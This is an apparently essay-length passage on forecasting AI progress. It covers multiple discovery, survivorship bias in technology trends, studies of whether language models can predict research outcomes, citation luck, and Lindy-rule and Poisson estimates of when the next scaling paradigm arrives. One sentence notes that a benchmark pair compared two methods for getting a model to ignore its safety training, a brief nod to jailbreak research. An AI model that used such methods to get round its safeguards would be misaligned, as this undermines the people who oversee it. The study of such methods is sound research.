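Aggregate prediction also works better if a discovery doesn't depend on one particular person. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Merton, 1961) reports on a study of 264 such cases. Two people made the discovery in 179 of them, and three or more did in the other 85.

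Merton's numbers give a rough estimate of how replaceable a discoverer is. Suppose the number of people who independently make each discovery follows a Poisson distribution. The ratio of triple to double discoveries then implies an average of about 0.85 discoverers per discovery. If one discoverer had died young, there would still have been a 57% chance that someone else made the same discovery at around the same time.

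This model fits imperfectly, predicting about 11 cases with four discoverers and two with five or more, well below the actual numbers. The number of people who could have made a given discovery probably ranged from very few to many.

The larger problem is that the compilers were looking for multiple discoveries. Nobody assembled a complete list of discoveries and then counted how many had several discoverers, so we don't know what share were multiple. The compilers also had to decide when two discoveries were the same. A broad label such as "the telescope" can hide important differences, and a supposedly independent inventor may have heard about the earlier work. Independence is a problem in AI too. When DeepSeek published R1, four months after OpenAI released o1, it already knew that a reasoning model could work.

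Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that many discoveries did not depend on one person, but weak evidence about what share of discoveries this is true of. It also doesn't make the date of a discovery predictable. If several groups need the same instrument or amount of compute, they may all succeed soon after it becomes available, and a delay will hold all of them back.

### Smooth AI curves made from sudden advances

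In September 2026, three AI researchers discussed how this applies to their field: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked them what technical obstacle might prevent radically transformative superintelligence by 2036.

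According to the abridged Chinese translation by 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that the long straight line of Moore's law had required many separate innovations. He sees the same pattern in language models, where pretraining began to give diminishing returns, reinforcement learning then provided a new curve, and the two together look like one straight line. He thinks progress could level off if the next step requires another such discovery and today's models can't find it even with much more compute.

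He also described sudden changes within a single training run. A model's success rate on one task may jump from 0.5% to 90%, but the average over dozens of tasks rises steadily. With 60 tasks, each such jump would raise the average by only about 1.5 percentage points.

The average over 60 tasks is more reliably smooth than the line through pretraining and reinforcement learning. The average can be smooth because many small jumps happen at different times, so one late jump makes little difference. The line has only two segments, so a missing third would be obvious.

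The comparison with Moore's law is weaker for the same reason. On Farmer and Lafond's figures, transistor prices varied about as much as they would have with four equal, independent advances a year, or more than 100 over the 38 years of data. This estimate is rough because prices also vary for other reasons. But even if it is several times too high, transistors had far more advances than language models have had paradigms, so luck had more chances to average out.

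Schulman was also cautious about predicting individual advances. He recalled that in OpenAI's early days, some people expected next-word prediction to be a poor route to intelligence, because the important parts of language make up so little of the loss. He said the most important advances often came from models generalising in ways nobody had good reason to expect. He also said people repeatedly call a new model AGI and then find that it "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He thought it was hard to predict how many more times this would happen.

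Patel thought it would be strange if the progress since 2012 stopped just before AI could outperform people at research and development, and Millidge agreed. Their argument has some force because the trend has already continued through at least one change of method. But a long trend doesn't necessarily contain many independent tests. Ten years of rising scores may include thousands of small improvements but only one time when an old method slowed down and researchers had to replace it.

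### Do we only study the trends that continued?

Moore's law is famous partly because it lasted so long. If it had stopped after five years, few people would know of it. A forecaster who judges trends by the well-known examples will therefore overestimate how often trends continue.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had no statistically significant improvement, including petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose estimated cost rose by roughly 14% a year. They chose which to remove using each technology's full record. A forecaster partway through the period would have seen some promising early cost declines without knowing which technologies would end up among the 13.

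Nagy and colleagues were less selective. They used all the available series that met a few basic requirements, including at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production. But a product that companies abandoned after four years could not meet the ten-year requirement.

Hindcasting removes some of the bias. Researchers test forecasts from every possible starting date in each series, including those just before a slowdown, so they can't keep only the successful predictions. Farmer and Lafond also repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew in the same way, so a few unusual products are unlikely to explain the result. Neither method accounts for trends that ended too early for anyone to record.

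The cost studies therefore support only the claim that when a technology has been improving for years, we can estimate how far its future cost is likely to depart from the trend. They don't measure how often a new trend lasts long enough to be worth studying. For an arbitrary technology, a forecaster should allow for roughly the one-in-five share that Farmer and Lafond removed, and probably more to account for technologies that left no record. The same caution applies to AI's capability trend, which attracted many forecasters because it had already continued for years.

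### What can two to six paradigms tell us?

The table shows that we can learn little from a count of two to six paradigms, even under the favourable assumptions that paradigms arrive independently at a constant rate and that the list is complete.

| Past paradigms | Relative spread if we knew the rate | Relative error when predicting an equally long period | 95% interval for the expected number |
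|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 100% | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 3 | 58% | 82% | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 71% | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 6 | 41% | 58% | 2.2 to 13.1 |

If we have seen two paradigms so far, the highest plausible rate of new paradigms is about 30 times the lowest, and even if we have seen six, it is still about six times the lowest. If we expect one paradigm in some period, there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more, so a few quiet years or two paradigms in quick succession are weak evidence that the rate has changed.

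A longer list doesn't solve the problem. Alexander gets six entries by going back to the 1950s, when far fewer people worked on AI and computers were much slower. To use all six, a forecaster must assume the rate has stayed the same since then or guess how it has changed. The entries also differ greatly in size, which makes their combined effect even less predictable than their number.

Aggregation helps forecasters more over short horizons. Over the next year, AI progress will probably depend mostly on many improvements within existing paradigms, such as better data, better training recipes and larger runs. A forecaster can project their combined effect and base the error bars on how accurate past forecasts were. Over ten years, progress depends much more on whether existing paradigms stop yielding gains and new ones replace them, and averaging over many small improvements doesn't remove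 that uncertainty.

A forecaster also cannot avoid the small sample by counting ordinary breakthroughs instead. Suppose AI produces 400 notable results a year, and one in 1,000 of them opens a scaling paradigm. New paradigms would then arrive every two and a half years on average. The figure of 400 might be accurate to within 5%, but the one-in-1,000 share can only be estimated from the same two to six paradigms.

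## Can individual research results be predicted?

A forecaster may try to predict which of two ideas will work better, how an experiment will come out, whether an advance will happen by a given date, or which paper will matter later. Researchers have tested all four kinds of prediction. Language models can learn to pick the better of two ideas, but they have done no better than chance at predicting whether an advance will happen. Scientists are usually wrong about how new experiments will come out, but they have a good sense of which ones they can predict.

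### Which of two ideas will work better?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave language models pairs of AI research ideas and asked which had performed better. In one pair, both ideas were ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers and paired two ideas only if the same paper had tested both. The winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks. The training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended in June 2024, so each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one newer idea.

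Even with access to older papers, GPT-4.1 chose correctly only 51.9% of the time. Training it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs raised its accuracy to 77%. The same training helped GPT-3.5 much less, raising its accuracy from 45.0% to 53.7%. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning brought no gain, even when only the reasoning that had led to a right answer was kept. The researchers suspect that much of this reasoning was unsound.

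They then asked 25 researchers who work on language models to judge 45 of the pairs, with five researchers on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). Someone guessing at random would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, so the model probably has some skill on these pairs. The size of its lead over the researchers is very uncertain.

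The trained model also scored 63.6% on a set of 35 unpublished ideas, some of them generated by AI. This is a stricter test because the new method usually wins the comparisons reported in its own paper, so a model could score well on published ideas by learning to spot which one is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts. The model's accuracy hardly changed when the older idea was the winner, or when they attached the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea. The model slightly favoured longer descriptions.

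*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result using public records of benchmark scores. Small models trained on past comparisons did at least as well as leading models. The study covers only language processing, and it doesn't show whether a research team would choose better projects with the models' help.

In an earlier test, BrainBench, each question shows two versions of a neuroscience abstract, the original and one with an altered finding. According to *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), neuroscientists picked the version they believed, while the researchers counted the version that was less surprising to a language model as its choice. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that the models scored higher than the neuroscientists, and that they were more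 often right when they were more confident.

Models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, so the test doesn't require reading an argument from start to finish. It may be enough to have learned which findings usually go with which methods. That helps in predicting ordinary results, but a method that always picks the less surprising text is likely to do worst on results that nobody expected.

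### Why picking the better option is not foreseeing a breakthrough

In all these tests, someone else had already come up with the options. A model that can choose between two ideas might have picked the transformer over a rival design in 2017, but it couldn't have done so in 2015 because nobody had proposed the transformer yet.

Researchers also have to choose among far more than two ideas. Suppose a field has 1,000 untested ideas and one of them is a breakthrough. If a model has a 77% chance of ranking the breakthrough higher in each comparison, about 230 other ideas will rank above it on average. A team that can test only the top 20 would probably miss it. A breakthrough may be easier to tell apart from an ordinary idea than two ordinary ideas are from each other, but even with 99% accuracy, about ten ideas would rank above it.

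Finally, predicting which idea wins is different from predicting by how much. In Wen and colleagues' data, a small gain on three benchmarks out of five counts the same as a large gain on all five. The comparisons also reflect the amount of compute the original researchers used. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks was modest in small models and grew with compute. A forecaster looking for a scaling paradigm needs to know which idea will win with 1,000 times more compute, and few papers contain that result.

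A model like this can still save a team a lot of work by telling it what to try first.

### How will an experiment come out?

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment's setup and measurements, and the model has to predict the outcome. About 40% are multiple choice, 32% require a written explanation, and 28% require a number within a range that experts considered acceptable. The models had no web search, so they couldn't look up the papers.

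The 15 models tested got between 14% and 26% right. Human experts, each working in their own specialty, got about 20%. Guessing explains part of these scores. If each multiple-choice question had one right answer among three or four options, guessing on those questions alone would give an overall score of 10% to 13%.

The experts did much better at judging their own chances. They rated each question from 1 (impossible to answer without running the experiment) to 5 (very feasible to answer by reasoning). They were right on about 5% of the questions they rated 1 and about 80% of those they rated 5. They got only about 20% right overall, so they can have given a 5 to no more than about one question in five.

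The models' own ratings were almost useless, because the models got about 20% of the questions right however confident they were. But the models were also more accurate on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable. This suggests that some experiments are more predictable than others, whoever is making the prediction, and that the experts could identify which ones while the models couldn't.

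The models' accuracy rose by only about three percentage points on average when experts supplied relevant facts from earlier papers, and it usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes.

### Will an advance happen, and when?

This is the closest of the four tasks to forecasting a new paradigm. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Their question set, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The natural science advances come from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances come from lists of popular papers and from new benchmark records. Biology (1,234 papers) and AI (1,141) make up about half of the advances.

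The researchers asked up to four kinds of question about each advance. For an imaginary paper on a new battery, they might ask whether this type of battery will reach a certain capacity by a certain date, which of several chemical approaches will make it possible, and when it will happen. They might also describe the problem and ask the model to propose a solution. For the yes-or-no questions, they added versions with an altered claim, so that a model that always answered yes would score about 50%.

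The table shows averages across the six models tested: GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 3.3 from Meta.

| Question | Score | Results by field |
|---|---|---|
| Will the advance happen by the date? | Share correct, with 50% as chance | From 46.4% (materials science) to 51.6% (medicine) |
| Which approach will make it possible? | Share correct | 65.4% in environmental science, 64.0% in neuroscience, 63.5% in biology, 53.4% in AI, 48.1% in chemistry |
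| When will it happen? | 1 for the exact month, falling with distance | 0.481 in AI, 0.286 in medicine, 0.272 in biology, 0.236 in physics, 0.198 in chemistry |
| How would you solve the problem? | Grade from 0 to 10 | 4.05 in biology, the highest of any field |

The models could often recognize the approach that later worked, but in every field their predictions of whether the advance would happen were at or near chance. They were also overconfident on the yes-or-no questions, where the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy averaged between 16 and 31 percentage points.

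The grades for proposed solutions are harder to interpret. Another language model assigned them based on relevance, detail, novelty and feasibility, so they are closer to marks for a research proposal than to a measure of whether the tested model predicted what scientists would do.

The score for dates is e^(−0.1d), where d is the number of months between the guess and the true date. The models scored about as well as a forecaster who was always off by seven months in AI, 13 months in biology and 16 months in chemistry. AI may be easier partly because some of its questions are about benchmark records, which tend to rise in small, frequent steps. A forecaster can extrapolate from past records without knowing what method will produce the next one. The AI result is therefore weak evidence that anyone could predict when a new training method will appear.

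### How the researchers kept the answers out of the models

A test like this is valid only if the model's training data doesn't contain the answer. That data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. A paper that *Nature* published after the cutoff may have been online as a preprint a year earlier, so Wu and colleagues searched several databases for the earliest public version of each paper and used its date. They also removed any names or abbreviations that the paper had introduced. When models proposed solutions, a grader with web search checked them for information from after the cutoff and gave no credit to any that contained it.

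The researchers also tested whether the models failed because they lacked background knowledge, by giving them more material from before the cutoff. The *knowledge gap* is the part of the shortfall that this material can make up for, and the *forecasting gap* is the part that remains. For GPT-5.4's guesses about dates, the knowledge gap was 0.07 and the forecasting gap was 0.44, so the extra material helped but most of the shortfall remained.

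Wu and colleagues gave human participants the same evidence as GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, and the humans did better. They answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67.0% of the questions about approaches, against 40.0%. They also scored higher on dates, at 0.65 against 0.54. Their results are the best evidence here that individual advances are partly predictable.

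This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the people took the test after the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognized, but someone who follows AI may remember roughly what worked without remembering the paper. GPT-4o was also a 2024 model and one of the weakest forecasters of dates in the group. Comparing people with newer models on advances that had not yet happened would be more informative.

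### Were the models really too pessimistic?

All six models tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues conclude that this bias is systematic and warn that it could delay investment in fast-moving fields.

The choice of questions could produce much of this pattern by itself. Every advance in the main set had happened by March 2026. Suppose that in 2024 a sensible forecaster gives 20 possible advances a median date of 2027. Some will arrive in 2025 and others in 2029, but only the early ones can appear in the test. The forecaster's median date will be too late for every one of those, even if the forecasts were right on average across all 20.

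The researchers also compared the models with a simple method that gives every advance the same date, the average of the true dates. This method beat all six models, scoring 0.857 over the period used for GPT-5.4, for example. But no forecaster could know that average in advance, so the comparison mainly shows that the true dates lie close together and that the models guessed well outside that range.

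CUSP also includes questions about events that had not yet happened, which avoids most of this problem. In one, the researchers told the models that the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents, stood at 79.60% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. But this is only one question, and the questions that resolve first are again the ones where progress was fast.

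Wu and colleagues say their results concern single events and leave open whether models are equally limited in forecasting whole fields or scientific paradigms.

### Can a model write next year's papers?

In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict what future papers would contain. They collected 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. For each paper from the second year, they gave a model the earlier work that the paper relied on most and asked it to write the new paper's title and abstract. Another model then rated how closely the result matched the real title and abstract, on a scale of 1 to 10.

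Some predictions were very close to actual papers. One paper showed that a language model has an internal signal for whether it can answer a question from the text it is given, and that adjusting this signal changes how often the model declines to answer. An agent built on GPT-5, given six earlier papers and access to the older literature, proposed nearly the same idea and received a score of 9.

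This agent averaged 5.86. The abstract of a randomly chosen earlier paper scored 4.31, and a paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10, so the agent's average was about a quarter of the way from the earlier paper's score to the paraphrase's.

It was also given a large hint, since much of having a new idea is choosing which earlier work to combine. When Ajith and colleagues gave systems only the authors' names and asked them to predict the key references, the best system found only 6% or 7% of them near the top of its list. Predicting co-authors was much easier, and the best system for that task found about a third of them.

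The models also simulated a whole year of research day by day, with each day's invented papers added to the literature that later ones could build on. The invented papers were less varied than the real ones and became more alike over time. This is a problem for forecasting breakthroughs, because a breakthrough is more likely to be an unusual paper than a typical one.

### Which paper will matter?

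Once a paper exists, a forecaster can try to predict how much attention it will get. The best system in *PreScience* used a paper's text, its references and its authors' records to predict citations over the next 12 months. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.53, so the system could usually tell a likely success from a likely failure. It predicted citation counts poorly, with an average error of 4.3 citations when the average paper received 5.8. Most papers get very few citations and a few get a great many, and the system often failed to identify the highly cited ones.

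Predicting when a scientist will write their best paper is even harder. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) describes the *random impact rule*, under which a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found the same for artists' most expensive works and directors' highest-rated films.

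If a scientist writes 50 papers, each has a 2% chance of being the best. If 20 of the 50 come from one busy five-year period, there is a 40% chance that the best paper is among those 20. A forecaster can expect more from productive years but can't tell which paper will be the best. Productivity isn't easy to predict either. According to CU Boulder's *The possibilities and limits of using data to predict scientific discoveries*, only about a third of 2,453 computer scientists followed the conventional pattern of an early peak and a slow decline.

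The rule is about timing, and scientists do differ in how influential their work is. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes a simple model of this, in which the citations a paper receives in ten years are

c₁₀ = Q × P

Each scientist has a fixed Q, while P is luck, drawn again for each paper. A scientist with twice another's Q can expect twice as many citations per paper. But the scientist with the lower Q will still write the more cited paper whenever their P is more than twice as large, and P varies widely. This is one reason we can learn little about an author from a single famous paper. *Success and luck in creative careers* points out that a high Q requires consistently successful work.

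The timing is not always random. *Hot Streaks* found that a person's biggest successes tend to come closer together than chance would predict. A forecaster who has just seen a scientist write one very influential paper should therefore raise the odds of another soon. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) compared several groups of researchers and found random timing in all but one, university faculty whose careers were aligned by the year they received tenure.

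All these studies measure importance by citations, which partly reflect fashion. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* mentions an estimate, based on how misprints spread between papers, that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. An early lucky citation can therefore lead to many more.

### Papers that nobody noticed for years

Researchers use the term *sleeping beauties* for papers that attract almost no attention for years or decades and then become important. CU Boulder gives the example of a 1935 quantum mechanics paper by Einstein, which scientists cited only modestly for several decades before it became one of the most important in the field.

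*Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) says that existing citation models can't predict the late recognition of papers that were long ignored. It also says that the most extreme cases often became important in a discipline other than their own. These cases are especially hard to predict because a forecaster would have to know what another field will need many years from now.

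Chance alone produces some sleeping beauties. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulated scientists who cite papers at random or copy other people's references, and one paper in the simulation went unnoticed for ten years before its citations rose sharply. But *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* compared real citations with a random model and found more extreme cases in the real data. Luck probably explains many of the mild cases but fewer of the extreme ones.

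Going through old, ignored papers one by one is unlikely to be a good way to find the next breakthrough. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*, found that a paper's chance of being taken up falls rapidly the longer it has been neglected. They also found that a constant fraction of medical papers become sleeping beauties (papers taken up after years of neglect), so a forecaster can estimate roughly how many there will be but has little idea which ones.

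### Expected discoveries and surprises

Not all research results support the claim that research is "unpredictable individually". *Data-driven predictions in the science of science* (Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra, 2017) arranges 17 famous discoveries from unexpected to expected. Penicillin, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the background radiation from the early universe are at the unexpected end, while gravitational waves, the structure of DNA and the human genome sequence are at the expected end. Expected discoveries follow a build-up of theory and evidence and fit what scientists already believe.

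The arrangement is a judgement made in hindsight, and the structure of DNA may have looked less inevitable in 1950. But it matches the results from SciPredict, where experts could tell in advance which experiments they could predict. Calling individual results unpredictable is about right for penicillin but too strong for gravitational waves.

Even when a discovery is expected, its timing can be hard to predict. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. For most of that time, a well-informed physicist could have predicted the discovery and roughly what kind of machine it would require, but not the decade. Knowing that such a machine is under construction helps much more in predicting the date than knowing the theory does.

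In AI, a new record on an existing benchmark is usually expected, because developers are working towards it and past scores show how fast they are improving. A new training method is harder to classify, because many researchers may expect some method to solve a known problem, such as learning from tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, without knowing which method will solve it or when.

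Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Clauset told CU Boulder that funders tend to reinvest in people and subjects that have succeeded before. If an algorithm predicts that a topic will succeed and the topic then gets more money, its success is partly a result of the prediction. This may explain some of the measured skill in forecasting citations.

### Do several forecasters do better than one?

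Combining forecasts helps if the forecasters have some skill and make different mistakes. Suppose five people each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two ideas, and their errors are independent. Their majority will be right 68% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, the majority will also be right 50% of the time, however many people vote.

The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study seem to have been in the second situation. Individuals agreed with the majority on their pair 75.1% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if five people flipped coins. Since the majority was right 48.9% of the time, this agreement rate implies that a typical individual was right about half the time, so there was almost no skill to combine.

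Wen and colleagues also report that the best researcher on each topic scored 60.0% on average, but this is no evidence that listening to the best individual works better than voting. They picked the best researcher using the same pairs they used to calculate the score, and each topic had only about nine pairs. If all 25 researchers had guessed independently, the best of the five on each topic would have averaged about 69% by luck.

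For dates and quantities, averaging works in a similar way. If each forecast has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five forecasts reduces the typical error by about 23%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by only 29%. Forecasters who read the same papers and talk to the same people probably have highly correlated errors. Averaging also can't remove a bias that everyone shares. All six models in CUSP erred on the late side, so their average would also have been too late.

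Predicting results in aggregate also has limits, separate from those of combining forecasters' predictions. Ajith and colleagues grouped AI papers into 202 topics and tried to predict how each topic's share of all papers would change over a year. Their best simple method explained only 17% of the variation. A topic's share depends on many researchers' choices, but those choices often shift together when a new result or product gets their attention. Ajith and colleagues tried only a few basic methods, so more sophisticated ones may do better.

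## What do base rates say about the date of the next paradigm?

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, used as a starting estimate for the future. A forecaster can estimate one for scaling paradigms from the time since the last paradigm, or from the number of paradigms on a list and the years it covers. Depending on the method and the list, the chance of a new paradigm in the three years after December 2026 ranges from about 20% to almost 60%.

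### Alexander's estimate

In Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander responded to people who think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He supposes they are right and estimates the wait from the time since the last paradigm. The transformer was nine years old, so he expects a paradigm of that size in another nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives sixteen more years and a 25% chance within about five. Some people expect language models to reach AGI without a new paradigm in a similar time, about three to five years, so in his view needing one doesn't rule out AGI by the early 2030s.

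Alexander calls his rule Lindy's Law. One argument for it comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose t years have passed since the last paradigm, and today is a random moment in the gap between that paradigm and the next. If the next one is more than s years away, the t years so far make up less than t/(t + s) of the whole gap. A random moment falls in that early part of the gap with probability t/(t + s), so

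P(no new paradigm in the next s years) = t / (t + s)

This equals 50% when s = t, so the median wait is as long as the time already passed. It equals 75% when s = t/3, which gives Alexander's three years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning.

The same rule applies to smaller paradigms if the clock starts with o1's release in September 2024, 2.25 years before December 2026.

| Last paradigm of this size | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within three years |
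|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years | 16% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 25% |
| o1 (2024) | 2.25 | 9 months | 2.25 years | 6.75 years | 57% |

For a paradigm the size of o1, this means a 25% chance by September 2027, a 50% chance by March 2029, and a 75% chance by September 2033.

These dates depend on which event we count from. If we count from the first use of transformer language models at scale, with GPT-3 in 2020, Alexander's nine years become six and his 25% point moves from three years to two. But we are then forecasting the next paradigm's first large-scale use, whereas counting from the 2017 transformer paper forecasts the next such paper. Alexander expects the delay between paper and large-scale use to be short next time. He says that most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT were spent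 scaling up, and that AI companies already have the compute.

### Median or average?

Under this rule the average wait is infinite, because very long waits remain likely enough to dominate the average. If nine years have already passed, for example, there is a 1% chance of waiting more than another 891 years.

In an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander wrote that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has. The average here has to be the median, which fits his numbers. For example, he gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of ending within two years, and 2/(7 + 2) is 22%.

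If the average wait equalled the time so far, the chance of no event would instead be the square of t/(t + s), as Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect*. Nine years without a transformer-sized paradigm would then give a 25% chance of one within 1.4 years and a median wait of 3.7 years. Ord also describes a process in which something's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls too low. The chance of no event is then the square root of t/(t + s), which puts the 25% point at seven years and the median at 27. All three formulas are versions of the Lindy rule, so anyone using it has to explain why they chose theirs.

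### Does the Lindy rule apply to inventions?

People usually apply the Lindy rule to things that last, such as books in print. If a book has sold for 300 years, its sales show that readers still want it. The length of a gap between two paradigms isn't evidence of quality in this way, so applying the rule to gaps needs a different justification.

Ord provides one. Suppose paradigms arrive at a constant rate k, but we don't know k and consider every value between 0 and some maximum K equally likely. The chance of t years without an arrival, averaged over all these rates, is

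(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

Once Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt). Dividing its value at t + s by its value at t gives t/(t + s), the same formula as before. Here, a long wait is evidence that paradigms are rare, not a cause of delay, so the longer a forecaster has waited, the longer they should expect to keep waiting.

This argument works only for someone who knows nothing else about the rate. Ord points out that data on other lifetimes of the same kind will generally change the answer, and Alexander's own list contains such data. Deep learning was at least as large as the transformer, so the list has one arrival of that size, the transformer itself, in the 16 years after deep learning. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is 17%. If we include the two older entries, which are larger still, the chance is 12%. Alexander's 25% is higher than both of these estimates, which assume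 a constant rate. He would probably reply that the rate is rising, since he treats the Lindy rule as an upper bound on the wait.

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves identified a more basic problem with Gott's argument. The argument starts with the chance of observing a certain age given the total duration. We want the reverse, the chance of a certain total duration given the age, and we can't get that without assuming something about which durations were likely in the first place. Gott's argument, as set out above, skips this step. Caves gives the example of a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her a one-in-three chance of living past 150, because it ignores everything we know about human lifespans.

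The Lindy rule is hard to test on real inventions. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tries it on the roofed carts in which swimmers changed from about 1735 to the early 1920s. Doubling the carts' age gave a total lifespan within 25% of the truth for only about a quarter of that time. The same would be true of anything, because the estimate is that close only when between 37.5% and 62.5% of a lifespan has passed, which is always a quarter of it. The carts are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that inventions follow the rule.

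Gott's successful predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. In 1993 he gave 95% ranges for how much longer 44 Broadway plays would run, and by 2016 all 42 that had closed were within their ranges. But his method gives enormous ranges, such as 12 weeks to 351 years of remaining life for something nine years old. Ord shows that if people estimate remaining life throughout a thing's existence, the Lindy estimate will be too high as often as it is too low, however lifetimes are distributed. This is true even of human lifespans, for which the Lindy estimate is a terrible guide.

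### Are forecasters asking at a special moment?

That balance between high and low estimates depends on people asking at times spread evenly over the gap between paradigms. Forecasters are probably more likely to ask about the next paradigm soon after the last one. In December 2024, three months after o1, the Lindy rule gave a 50% chance of another paradigm by March 2025 and an 89% chance by December 2026. Alexander's 2026 list has nothing after 2024. NVIDIA has added agents to its own list, but most of the gains from agents so far look like ordinary test-time compute. A forecaster who used the rule that early would probably have been much too optimistic.

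The estimate could also be biased in the other direction. People may ask about new paradigms when the existing ones seem to be running out, which is also when companies have more reason to look for a replacement. Alexander thinks that if scaling stopped working, AI companies would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and one of them would work. If he is right, widespread worry about a slowdown would be a sign that the next paradigm is closer than the Lindy rule implies.

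It is unclear which bias is stronger. The clock that started with o1 is more exposed to the first bias, because 2.25 years is short enough that a few months change the forecast a lot.

### Estimating a rate from the lists

A forecaster can use more of the evidence by counting all the paradigms on a list. If they arrive independently at a constant rate, as in a Poisson process, we can estimate the rate by dividing the number of arrivals by the years they took. The first entry doesn't count as an arrival, because we chose to start the period on its date and so would have an entry there whatever the rate was.

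Jack Morris's list, for example, starts in 2012 and has three later entries. Three arrivals in the 14 years to 2026 make 0.214 a year. The chance of at least one in the next three years is then

1 − e^(−3 × 0.214) = 47%

The table repeats this calculation for the other dated lists, with years rounded to whole numbers. Alexander gives only a decade for neural networks, the 1950s, so we start his full list in 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt published his work on the perceptron, an early neural network. Starting in 1950 would lower the result from 20% to 18%. The last column shows how much the result could vary across the 95% interval for the estimated rate.

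| List | Arrivals after the first | Years to December 2026 | Chance of a new paradigm within three years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | 1 | 8 | 31% | 1% to 88% |
| Morris | 3 | 14 | 47% | 12% to 85% |
| Alexander, full list | 5 | 68 | 20% | 7% to 40% |
| Alexander, from 2010 | 3 | 16 | 43% | 11% to 81% |

Wei's list is almost useless here because it has only one arrival, which is compatible with nearly any rate. Alexander's full list gives the narrowest range, but it has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Starting after that gap more than doubles the estimate, to 43%, though the author and method are the same. A forecaster who prefers the higher figure has to argue that AI research before 2010 was a different process, and that the later start isn't just a way to leave out years without a new paradigm.

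The ranges may still be too narrow. They are calculated as if arrivals were independent, but Silverberg and Verspagen found that basic innovations in the wider economy cluster at irregular intervals.

### How much does the prior matter?

The table treats the estimated rate as if it were the true one, apart from the last column. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, average over all possible rates instead. They start with a prior, a set of weights on the possible rates, chosen so that the answer doesn't depend on whether we measure time in days or years. If n events arrived in the T years after the first, the chance of none in the next s years is

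(1 + s/T)^(−n)

The formula fails if nothing has arrived since the first event, because it then gives a zero probability of any future arrival. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend adding one imaginary event to the count, which changes the exponent to −(n + 1). This is equivalent to starting with all rates equally likely, as in Ord's derivation.

When a list has a single entry, n is zero and their recommended formula becomes T/(T + s), the Lindy rule. Alexander's method is therefore the same as this one applied to only the latest paradigm.

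Including the imaginary event changes the estimate a lot when there are few real events. It raises the estimated chance of a new paradigm within three years from 27% to 47% on Wei's list and from 44% to 54% on Morris's, but only from 19% to 23% on Alexander's full list.

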